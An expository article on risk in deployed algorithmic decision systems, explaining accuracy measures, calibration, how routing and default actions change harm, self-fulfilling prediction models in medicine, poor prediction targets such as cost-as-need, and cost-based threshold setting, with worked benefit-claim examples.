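# Risk in deployed AI decision systems: classification, routing, incentives and drift

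## How a deployed decision system works and what accuracy measures

A decision system is a model together with the rules, staff, deadlines and actions that turn its output into a consequence for someone. The model takes in facts about a case and returns an estimate or a category, such as the chance that a benefit claim is invalid. Benefits agencies use decision systems to choose which claims to check, and insurers use them to decide which treatments to pay for. Hospitals, courts, lenders and online platforms also use them. These institutions usually have more cases than their staff can examine closely.

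A decision system can be only partly automatic. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains when federal departments must follow the country's rules on automated decisions. Under the guide, the rules cover software that only shows an officer a score or a summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. They do not cover software that only applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, because that software does not replace anyone's judgment.

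### The path of one case

When someone claims a state benefit, the agency gathers the application form, the payment history and perhaps records from the tax office. These data stand in for the claimant's real circumstances and may be wrong or out of date. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes both a person's recorded features and the recorded outcome as imperfect proxies for what the decision-maker wants to know.

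From the data the model computes a score, a number that usually estimates a probability, here the probability that the claimant is not entitled to the money. The agency then compares the score with a threshold and gives the claim a label. Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, write this step as

Ŷ = 1[R(X) > t]

where X stands for the data, R(X) for the score and t for the threshold. The label Ŷ is 1 if the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. An agency might call the claims with label 1 "high risk". A label that singles a case out for further action is a flag. The threshold may reflect a budget, i.e. how many claims the staff can check, or a view about which mistakes cost more.

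Routing rules then send the flagged claim to a caseworker, a queue, another model or an automatic action, such as sending a letter or stopping a payment. They also include a default action, which takes effect if nobody intervenes. For example, payments may stop if the claimant does not answer the letter before the deadline. Raji and colleagues stress that a score can affect outcomes only through the decisions it changes. If a caseworker learns that a claim carries an 80% risk but does what she would have done anyway, the score has had no effect on the claimant.

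The consequence also produces new data. If a caseworker investigates the claim, the agency records what she found and can use the result to train or test the next version of the model. If nobody investigates, the agency may never learn whether the claim was valid. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" when an institution knows the true outcome only for the cases it chose to act on. Pagan and colleagues give the examples of lenders, who learn about repayment only from people who received a loan, and employers, who learn about skills only from the candidates they hired. If the institution retrains its model on such records, it creates a feedback loop in which this year's decisions affect the data used to produce next year's scores.

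### Where the score comes from

The simplest way to score a case is with a fixed rule. An agency might give a claim one point for each late form and one for each recent change of address, and flag it at three points. A statistical model instead uses past claims with known outcomes to estimate how much weight each feature should carry, then combines the weighted features into a probability. More complex machine-learning models also estimate a probability from past claims, but with fewer restrictions on how the features combine.

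A large language model, a system trained to predict text, can produce a score without any training on past claims. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) turned the answers of US census respondents into short sentences about age, sex, work and so on, then asked the model a multiple-choice question, such as whether the person's income was above or below $50,000. The score was the probability the model assigned to each answer letter as the next piece of text. In a separate experiment, they asked the model to give the probability as a number.

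The steps that follow a prediction are much the same whatever produces it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) applies one framework to everything from a regression on a few numbers to a language model, because in each case an institution has to decide what to do with the prediction.

### Counting correct and mistaken flags

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 (2%) are ineligible. Its system flags 90% of the ineligible claims and leaves 95% of the eligible ones unflagged. A confusion matrix, which compares the system's labels with the true ones, gives the following counts.

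| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 true positives (TP) | 4,900 false positives (FP) | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 false negatives (FN) | 93,100 true negatives (TN) | 93,300 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all claims with the correct label | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 94.9% |
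| Sensitivity, or recall | share of ineligible claims that the system flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| Specificity | share of eligible claims that the system leaves alone | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | share of flagged claims that are ineligible | TP / (TP + FP) | about 27% |

The agency's system has an accuracy of 94.9%, but a system that flagged nobody would reach 98% by labelling all 98,000 eligible claims correctly, without finding a single ineligible one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) notes that the further the share of positive cases falls below one half, the easier it becomes to beat a model on accuracy by calling everyone low risk. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects this problem, giving the agency's system 92.5% and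 the system that flags nobody 50%. But it does not show that nearly three in four of the agency's flags are wrong.

Sensitivity and specificity start from the truth, which nobody knows when the claim comes in. Precision starts from the flag, and so it is the figure that a caseworker with a flagged file on her desk needs. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the formula that links them, in which prevalence means the share of cases that truly have the property:

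precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For the claims, precision is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), again about 27%. False positives outnumber correct flags because 5% of the many eligible claims is more than 90% of the few ineligible ones. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision would rise to about 67% if a tenth of claims were ineligible and fall to about 8% if one in 200 were. A precision figure from one population therefore may not hold in another. Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, but add that these can also vary indirectly with the population.

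Very different systems can also have similar precision. The prostate-cancer test that Monaghan and colleagues use as their example has a precision of 26%, almost the same as for the claims. But it flags 1,889 of 2,162 men, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of only 16%.

Each component measure can be misleading on its own. A system can reach perfect sensitivity by flagging every claim, or perfect specificity by flagging none. A system that correctly flags one blatant case and nothing else has 100% precision, even if it lets 1,999 other ineligible claims through.

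### Ranking and calibration

All the figures so far depend on where the agency put its threshold. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

AUC = P(S₁ > S₀) + ½ P(S₁ = S₀)

S₁ is the score of a random ineligible claim and S₀ that of a random eligible one. To compute the AUC for the 100,000 claims, an analyst would compare each of the 2,000 ineligible claims with each of the 98,000 eligible ones, a total of 196 million pairs, and find the share of pairs in which the ineligible claim scored higher. Scores unrelated to eligibility give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC can't be calculated from the confusion matrix alone, because the matrix records only which side of the threshold each claim fell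 on.

The AUC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but the agency's threshold would then catch few claims or none. Some researchers call the AUC misleading when positive cases are rare. Van Calster and colleagues disagree, arguing that it measures ranking properly, but they also hold that no AUC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

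Calibration concerns the size of the scores. A model is calibrated if, for every score r that it gives,

P(Y = 1 | S = r) = r

where Y = 1 means that the claim is ineligible. Of the claims with a score of 0.30, in other words, 30% should turn out to be ineligible. Analysts often check this by sorting cases into bands, commonly ten, and computing the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |s_b − y_b|

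For each band b, s_b is the average score, y_b is the observed share of positive cases and n_b is the number of cases. N is the total number of cases across all bands. A well-calibrated model can still rank cases poorly. For example, a model that gave all 100,000 claims a score of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but would not rank any claim above another.

Cruz and colleagues tested 17 language models on five census tasks and found that their scores ranked people well but were widely miscalibrated. Models trained further to follow instructions were overconfident when they answered multiple-choice questions. Asking them for a number instead improved calibration considerably but made their ranking slightly worse. Those models are now old, but *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) also reports poor calibration across many tasks, often with scores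 consistently too high or too low. Even so, the models' confidence often helped to separate reliable predictions from unreliable ones, which could allow a system to pass doubtful cases to a person.

In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), frontier models gave realistic survival estimates for cancer patients without special training, though they generally performed worse than methods built for the task. They failed a statistical test of calibration in most combinations of model, cancer type and patient group. The conventional method was also imperfectly calibrated, so an institution has reason to check calibration on its own cases whatever kind of model it uses.

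### What the measures leave out

Accuracy gives every error the same weight. In the claims example, the agency's system makes 5,100 errors and one that flags nobody makes 2,000, so the system that flags nobody is more accurate. Now suppose a missed ineligible claim costs the public m and a mistaken flag costs f, including the cost to the claimant. The agency's system then costs 200m + 4,900f, while flagging nobody costs 2,000m. The agency's system costs less only if 1,800m is greater than 4,900f, i.e. if a missed claim costs more than about 2.7 times as much as a mistaken flag. The confusion matrix doesn't show whether it does.

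A model's accuracy can fall without the model becoming less useful. Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, on data from 894 women. Its estimates were too low on average, so they recalibrated them. At a threshold of 10%, accuracy then fell from 79% to 69%. The higher scores had put more women over the threshold, so the model correctly flagged roughly 13 more malignant tumours and mistakenly flagged about 105 more benign ones. But a 10% threshold implies that nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for one that a patient needs. Net benefit, a measure that subtracts false positives from true positives, therefore counts each false positive as one ninth of a true positive. It was 0.444 after recalibration and 0.443 before. The journal version of the review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial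 intelligence models* (2025), sorts 32 measures into five domains, of which only clinical utility properly accounts for the consequences of errors.

Even a measure that weights errors by their consequences needs someone to set the weights, which depend on what a flag triggers. The 4,900 mistaken flags could lead to brief file reviews that the claimants never notice, or they could leave 4,900 households without income until someone corrects the mistake. Sensitivity, precision, AUC and calibration would be the same in both cases.

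These measures also do not show whether the action helps. A model can predict accurately in a system that does no good or does harm. For example, a hospital may correctly flag a patient as likely to deteriorate but have no treatment that would change the course of the illness. The action's effect is the difference between what happens to a person with the action and what would have happened without it, and an institution can observe only one of these outcomes for any one person.

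An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University attributes much of the harm from AI to interactions between technical and organisational parts, and concludes that even well-executed tests of a model are insufficient on their own. Besides the model's own errors, a decision system has four other sources of harm. Classification turns a score into a label, and a vague category or a badly placed threshold can mislabel people whose scores were sound. Routing determines what action follows from the label, and that action may be far too severe for a flag that is usually wrong. An agency, its contractors or its staff may have incentives to produce flags or denials whether or not these are correct. A system that worked well in its first year may drift as the claimants, the link between their data and the outcome, the model or the office procedure changes.

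## Why an accurate model can still do harm

A model's accuracy determines how many people an institution labels correctly and how many it labels wrongly. What then happens to those people depends on the institution. A simple sum shows how the two combine. Let n be the number of cases in each cell of the confusion matrix, and k the average cost, to everyone concerned, of how the institution treats a case in that cell. The total harm is

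H = n_TP k_TP + n_FP k_FP + n_FN k_FN + n_TN k_TN

A better model changes the counts, while different routing rules or default actions change the costs.

### One model, two default actions

In the example of the 100,000 benefit claims, the system flags 6,700 claims, of which 4,900 are valid. Suppose the agency can choose between two default actions for flagged claims. It can suspend the payment at once and restore it when the claimant proves the claim is valid, or it can telephone the claimant first and keep paying until it knows whether the claim is valid.

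The costs below are invented for illustration. A mistaken suspension costs $1,500 in missed rent, debts and staff time. A call costs $20, and paying an ineligible claimant while the agency checks the claim costs another $500. An ineligible claim that the system misses costs $3,000.

| Cell | Claims | Suspend first, each | Suspend first, total | Telephone first, each | Telephone first, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
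| True positives | 1,800 | $0 | $0 | $520 | $936,000 |
| False positives | 4,900 | $1,500 | $7,350,000 | $20 | $98,000 |
| False negatives | 200 | $3,000 | $600,000 | $3,000 | $600,000 |
| True negatives | 93,100 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | 100,000 | | $7,950,000 | | $1,634,000 |

Accuracy is 94.9% under both policies, but suspending first does nearly five times as much harm. To match the other policy's total harm by improving the model alone, the agency that suspends first would have to cut its false positives from 4,900 to about 690. That means raising specificity from 95% to 99.3% without missing any more ineligible claims.

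The flag's precision still matters, because an action that suits a very precise flag can be far too harsh for one that is usually wrong. If nine flags in ten were right, suspending first would be the cheaper policy on the same assumptions. Among ten flagged claims, one mistaken suspension would cost $1,500, whereas telephoning all ten claimants would cost $4,700. At the actual precision of 27%, suspending first is cheaper only if a mistaken suspension costs less than about $210.

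The harm from an error also varies between institutions. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues observe that a false positive in a résumé screen gives the employer a little extra work, while in criminal justice it can keep someone locked up. Adding up the losses also ignores how they are distributed, so ten people losing $150 each count the same as one person losing $1,500.

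### When a harmful policy makes the model look better

Many models predict something that has not happened yet, such as a death or a missed court date, so acting on the prediction can change the outcome. A benefit claim, by contrast, is valid or invalid whatever the agency does next. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a harmful policy can change outcomes in a way that improves the figure a hospital would use to check its model.

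Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of the side effects. It decides to reserve the therapy for the patients with the longest expected survival, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. The model correctly gives patients with fast-growing tumours worse odds, but those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy. The centre therefore stops treating the patients who were benefiting and continues to treat those who were not. The researchers note that doctors already use prognostic scores in small-cell lung cancer to avoid over-treating patients with poor prospects.

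The formal version has one feature X with two values, such as fast and slow growth. Before the model arrives, doctors follow a policy π₀ that treats either everyone or no one. The model f then estimates the probability of an outcome Y, and doctors treat only the patients above a threshold λ:

π_f(x) = 1 if f(x) > λ, and 0 otherwise

A model with its threshold is self-fulfilling if its AUC does not fall after deployment:

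AUC(π_f) ≥ AUC(π₀)

It is harmful if some group does worse than before. When Y = 1 is a good outcome such as survival, this means that for some value x

P_f(Y = 1 | X = x) < P₀(Y = 1 | X = x)

where P₀ and P_f are the probabilities under the old and the new policy.

A model can be accurate and harmful at the same time. For example, a hospital might have two groups of 1,000 patients. Treatment raises survival from 20% to 40% in the first group, while 70% of the second group survive with or without it. The hospital used to treat everyone, so a model fitted to its records predicts survival of 40% for the first group and 70% for the second. If the hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, it stops treating the first group, and 200 more of those patients die.

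| | Survivors before | Deaths before | Survivors after | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 400 | 600 | 200 | 800 |
| Second group | 700 | 300 | 700 | 300 |
| Total | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 1,100 |

Overall survival falls from 55% to 45%. With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors who come from the higher-scoring group, and specificity is the share of deaths in the lower-scoring one:

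AUC before = ½ (700/1,100 + 600/900) ≈ 0.65

AUC after = ½ (700/900 + 800/1,100) ≈ 0.75

Accuracy at the threshold also rises, from 65% to 75%, although the model has not changed. It looks better because 200 more people in the low-scoring group have died, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. If the hospital had withdrawn treatment from the other group instead, it would have saved as many courses of treatment and nobody would have died as a result.

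A model's AUC can also fall because acting on its predictions helps patients. Suppose a hospital has two equally large groups of patients, and 30% of one and 10% of the other would have a heart attack without treatment. The hospital previously treated no one, but now starts to treat the high-risk group. If the drug halves that group's risk, the overall heart attack rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, and the AUC falls from about 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that watched only the AUC might scrap a policy that was preventing heart attacks.

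Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUC means in each combination of old policy and new.

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
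| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The table omits the AUC on historical data because it doesn't affect the answer. Models that rank patients well are as prone to the problem as models that rank them badly. The problem can also occur with ordinary treatments. In simulations with moderate effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling cases even when treatment helped on average and the two groups responded to it similarly. In some of these cases, the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

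Calibration behaves differently. Write Y₁ for a patient's outcome with treatment and Y₀ for the outcome without it. A model that is calibrated on the historical data stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, for every x,

π₀(x) = π_f(x) or P(Y₁ = 1 | X = x) = P(Y₀ = 1 | X = x)

If a model passes both calibration checks, either doctors treat the group exactly as before or the treatment has no effect on it. The model has therefore not changed patients' outcomes, though it might still be useful for telling them what to expect.

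In the worked case, the model is miscalibrated for the first group because it predicts a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survive. But the error would be just as large if a new policy had raised the group's survival to 60%. If the hospital refitted the model to the new records to correct the error, the group's predicted survival would drop to 20%, and withholding treatment from that group would look even more reasonable.

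These results rest on the strong assumptions that the feature has two values, the earlier policy was the same for everyone, and the mix of patients does not change. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, and their models use many features. If several kinds of patient share a score, gains for some could cancel losses for others and leave the model calibrated even though the policy has affected all of them. The AUC can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a new laboratory test, so the table alone is not enough to diagnose a real deployment. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that a high AUC after deployment shows that a policy is safe. That idea has had some influence. Van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI centred on predictive performance.

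### Where the argument comes from

Researchers have known since at least the 1990s that a prediction becomes an intervention once doctors act on it. In one well-known example, a model for predicting death from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals had been sending these patients to intensive care, which lowered their risk. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed less attention would have withdrawn the care that produced the good results.

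In a well-known 2015 paper, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors argued the contrary view, that many policy problems need only a prediction. Their example was deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one doesn't affect the weather, and everybody knows that it keeps off the rain, so all you need is a forecast. They called such cases "prediction policy problems" and considered them important.

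*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues that few real problems are like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where an accurate forecast is enough to choose well. The paper examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about that person. A college may correctly predict that a student will drop out, but extra tutoring won't keep her if she is leaving because she is moving to another city. The decision can also change the outcome the model predicted. For example, higher bail can make reoffending more likely, and a higher interest rate can make a borrower less able to repay. Individually correct predictions can also add up to a bad result, as when a company hires the people likely to sell the most and ends up with staff who are rude to customers and to each other.

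Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, identified 47 possible examples of such systems, and studied eight closely. They concluded that seven flaws recur across all eight, and that any system of this kind is illegitimate unless its developer can justify it. They chose the eight cases for their consequences and reach, so the cases cannot show how common harm is. The evidence for some flaws is also only circumstantial. Several of the flaws concern predictions that are wrong or that measure the wrong thing. These flaws count against the systems, but they are not examples of accurate models doing harm, and the objection that the notorious systems were plainly inaccurate remains unanswered.

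Selbst and colleagues had earlier argued that the mistake lay in where engineers draw the boundary of a system. Computer scientists learn to treat a component as a black box with inputs and outputs, and fairness researchers had been trying to make the box fair. Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" that follow from this habit. The most relevant here is the framing trap, in which the designer leaves out part of the system that produces the result.

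The developer of a risk score for bail might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit. But the judge makes the decision, and judges follow such scores only some of the time. If a judge departs from the score more often for one group than for another, the guarantee may be worthless, even though every calculation behind it was correct. The economist Alex Albright points out in an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis that algorithms also affect decisions through the recommendations they inform, as well as through predictions.

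In *Beyond Safe Models* (2025), Terren applies the argument to regulation. He objects that the European Union's AI Act deals mainly with the properties of models and too little with whether the institutions using them have the right incentives, staff and means of appeal. One of his examples, a hiring tool that ranked candidates lower for having attended women's colleges, fits the argument poorly. By his own account, the tool had picked up the bias of past hiring decisions, so the fault was in the model as well as in its surroundings.

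The two papers on joining prediction to intervention turn these criticisms into a method. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers treat the arrival of a model as a change of policy, and compare it with what the institution would otherwise have done. Raji and colleagues take a more moderate position on the umbrella than Wang and colleagues do, although the two papers share authors. They accept that prediction is enough when the decision-maker already knows how the action affects the outcome. When she does not, she has to estimate the effect, and the two approaches can select different people:

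Targeting by risk: π(x) = 1[E(Y₀ | X = x) > t]

Targeting by benefit: π(x) = 1[E(Y₁ − Y₀ | X = x) > t]

The first rule selects people by their expected outcome without help, and the second by how much help would change that outcome. In the hospital example, treatment had a benefit of 20 percentage points in the first group and zero in the second group, so a rule based on benefit would have selected exactly the patients the hospital left untreated.

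But targeting by benefit is not always right. Many local homelessness services in the United States have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire meant to measure how likely someone is to return to homelessness without further support. A service might prioritize the people at greatest risk out of a duty to those worst off, and because risk is easier to estimate than the effect of help, but prioritizing those who would benefit most does more good on average when places are scarce. Raji and colleagues want institutions to make this choice openly instead of letting the tool they buy determine it.

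### The case for better prediction

Bail is the best-known field where better prediction promised large gains. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared an algorithm with judges deciding which defendants to jail before trial. The records showed only what released defendants did, a case of selective labels. The researchers therefore started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, used the algorithm to choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, and compared the results. In one simulation, using the algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

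Bail suits this approach because the immediate effect of jailing someone is largely known. A person in jail cannot skip a hearing or commit a crime outside. The bail decision is therefore closer to deciding whether to carry an umbrella than the radiotherapy decision is. But the figures come from simulations that assume the algorithm's choice takes effect, and real judges may ignore it. The simulations also leave out much of what jail does to the person. Wang and colleagues add that a prediction tool directs attention to whom to lock up and away from other ways to get people to court.

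A fair test also has to consider what the model would replace. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly and biased. With fixed eligibility rules, officials rarely state the rules' exact purpose or test whether they work, and interest groups lobby to have their own members added. A mediocre model might still do less harm than human judgement or fixed rules. But Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that simple formulas, which a clerk could work out by hand, are often about as accurate as machine learning.

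Even when a model helps, the institution might do more good by spending its money on something else. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares a better model with a larger programme. A planner can treat a share α of the population. The benefit of treatment varies from person to person with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the model explains a fraction γ² of that variance. If benefits follow a normal distribution, the total benefit per head of population is

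V = αμ + γσ φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of its cumulative distribution. The first term is what the planner would achieve by drawing names from a hat, and the second is what the model adds. Perdomo then defines the prediction-access ratio, the gain from a small expansion of the programme divided by the gain from an equally small increase in γ. When α is small, the ratio is roughly

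γ / α

Suppose a tutoring scheme has places for 2% of pupils and its model explains 9% of the variance in benefit, so that γ = 0.3. The ratio is then about 15, which means that places for one more pupil in every hundred would do about 15 times as much good as raising γ from 0.30 to 0.31. The school should therefore add places unless they cost more than about 15 times as much as the better model. Improving the model also makes sense when the scheme already reaches many people with a model that explains very little.

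Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, study programmes that try to find the people in greatest need, and measure success by the share of those people whom the programme screens. Suppose an employment office wants to find the worst-off 20% of jobseekers, can screen 20%, and has a model that explains 25% of the variance in outcomes. Under their formula for normally distributed outcomes, the office would find about 44% of them. A model that explains 45% of the variance would raise this to about 54%. Screening 40% of jobseekers with the original model would raise it to about 69%.

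In one theoretical analysis, a small improvement to a model has the greatest effect when the current model explains almost none or almost all of the variance. Most current systems fall in between, explaining about 20%. Results were similar on data from hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers, even though the data do not follow the distributions the theory assumes.

Neither result carries over to the benefit checks. Both papers study interventions that mostly help people, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. An agency that suspends payments first cannot make up for a weak model by flagging more people, since most of the extra flags would be mistakes and each mistake would cost a family its income. Perdomo notes that where an intervention can hurt people, predictions can also be used to rule out those it would hurt. Better prediction is therefore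 more valuable in a punitive system than in one that provides help, as long as the punitive action stays the same.

### Choosing a metric that includes outcomes

A defender of measurement could accept all of these examples and still reject the conclusion. On this view, the hospital's mistake was to track AUC when it cared about survival. If it had calculated average survival under each policy, it would have seen survival fall from 55% to 45%, and there would have been no paradox. The harm sum is also a metric, so the dispute would be about which metric to use, not whether good numbers can mislead.

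Research on automated control supports this reply. *All AI Models are Wrong, but Some are Optimal* (2025) sets out the conditions under which a predictive model leads to the best decisions in a standard mathematical framework for repeated choices under uncertainty. These conditions differ from those for the most accurate predictions, which implies that the model should be fitted to the performance measure of the decision. The paper notes that building a model directly from these conditions can be impractical in large systems, and suggests starting with an ordinary accurate model and adjusting it towards the goal.

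De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, criticise accuracy as a standard and argue that institutions should judge a model by its effects in the world, compared with those of their current practice. A model need not be perfect if it improves on that practice. The standard can count against a model, but it can also favour one, as in their example of a system for reducing jail populations. Its evaluators compared it with the court service's existing rule and found that it led to a smaller and more equitable jail population.

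The reply is right, but the new metric is harder to estimate. A developer can calculate accuracy, AUC and calibration from a file of past cases before anyone uses the model. Average survival under a new policy depends on what would have happened to patients if doctors had treated them differently, which the file does not contain. Estimating it requires further assumptions or an experiment, and outcomes such as loan repayment may take years to observe. Wang and colleagues argue that this removes much of the original appeal, which was that an institution could buy a tool and start using it.

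Past records may also contain the wrong outcome. As Coston, Kawakami and colleagues note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), a model that predicts re-arrest accurately may predict crime badly, because police do not arrest all offenders at the same rate. Replacing the AUC with "re-arrests prevented" would make the metric reflect outcomes, but it would still treat re-arrest as a measure of crime.

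Finally, a metric that includes outcomes depends on both the model and what the buyer does with its flags, so a vendor cannot calculate it before knowing how the buyer will respond.

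## Classification: how a score becomes a label

Before an institution can label anyone "high risk" or "fraudulent", it has to pick an outcome for the model to predict, set a threshold for the score, and decide what the label will mean to the people who act on it. A bad choice at any of these steps can mislabel people, even if the model predicts the chosen outcome accurately.

### What the model predicts

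Institutions often want to find something that no database records, such as medical need, danger to a child or dishonesty. The developer therefore trains the model to predict a recorded outcome that seems close enough, called the model's target.

The best-known example of a poor target comes from American health care in the 2010s. Many health systems used commercial software to choose patients for programmes that gave extra help to people with complex needs. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the software's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large teaching hospital, and used medical records to check whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill.

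At the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Patients with the same score later cost about the same whatever their race, so the model was good at predicting cost, which was its target. But cost was a poor guide to need because Black patients had less access to care, and the health system spent less on them than on White patients who were just as ill.

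*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* estimates the size of the racial disparity in which patients the software put forward. The researchers replaced healthier White patients in that group with sicker Black patients from below the cut-off, until the two races were equally ill at the cut-off. The Black share of the group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A different model would not necessarily close all of this gap.

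For the second estimate, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the software's maker on a target that combined cost and health, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

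Cost is a good target for an insurer forecasting its budget, but the hospital mistakenly treated a forecast of spending as a ranking of need.

One way to check a target is to see whether the scores also predict a related outcome that someone else recorded. Coston and colleagues call this predictive validity and give the example of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a county in Pennsylvania uses when someone reports possible child abuse. The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, which depends partly on the authorities' own decisions. Its developers found that children with high scores were also more likely to be hospitalized with an injury. This finding supports the target, but it provides little evidence about neglect that never causes an injury.

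A child-alert system in an unnamed Latin American country had a weaker justification for its target. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how their organisation, Eticas, audited the system in 2019 and 2020. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Each month it produced lists of children for local childhood offices in pilot areas to prioritise.

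The model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that separated them from their family, but officials presented its score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The auditors examined five candidate targets and found that this one was chosen because the model could predict it best, not because it was the closest measure of harm. A developer who chooses a target this way is likely to get a good performance figure whether or not the model identifies the children at risk.

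Many children suffer severe harm and never enter such a programme. There may be no place for them, a judge may decide against separation, or the agency may never hear of the case. The model therefore gave higher scores to children who resembled those the agency had already separated. Scores rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and a child with a relative who had passed through the agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. Eticas concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. Some of these patterns may also reflect real danger, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard accept in the case of relatives, but a target that depends on the agency's own past decisions cannot separate danger from poverty.

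The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher predictions than other children. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds and children without information about their parents, although the developers had excluded both groups from training and testing. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the commissioning institutions never published it, so outsiders cannot check these findings or tell whether anyone acted on them.

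### Where to put the threshold

Suppose a calibrated model gives a case probability p of having the property the institution is looking for. Let C_FP be the cost of a mistaken flag and C_FN the cost of a missed case, each measured against the cost of treating that case correctly. If the institution flags the case, it has a probability 1 − p of being wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − p) C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

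(1 − p) C_FP < p C_FN

Adding p C_FP to both sides and dividing by C_FP + C_FN gives the rule

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a missed case is nine times as bad as a mistaken flag, the threshold is 10%, as in the earlier example of ovarian tumours.

In the benefits agency example, which uses invented costs, the threshold depends heavily on the action. If the agency suspends payments first, a mistaken flag costs $1,500 and a missed ineligible claim costs $3,000, so it should flag claims with a probability above 33%. If it telephones first, a mistaken flag costs only $20. A missed ineligible claim still costs $3,000, but a detected one costs $520, a difference of $2,480. The threshold is then 20 / (20 + 2,480), or 0.8%. The agency should therefore telephone about a claim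 with a 10% chance of being ineligible, but not suspend payments, and it makes little sense to ask whether 10% is "high risk" without knowing which action will follow.

The rule can also be used to check an existing system. Precision is the average probability across all flagged cases, so if every flagged case is above the threshold, precision must be too. The agency's precision was about 27%. If the agency suspends payments first, its threshold is 33%, so at least some of its flags do more harm than good.

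The formula holds only if the probabilities are right, the costs are roughly the same for everyone, and the institution has enough staff to handle every flag. Many institutions instead flag a fixed share of cases, say the highest-scoring 5%, because that is as many as their staff can handle. The number of flags then stays the same however many of the cases are real, so if benefit fraud halved, a benefits agency would still flag as many people as before.

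The first section showed that precision falls as the property becomes rarer. The formula is easier to use when written in odds, with π for the prevalence, or base rate:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] × [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)]

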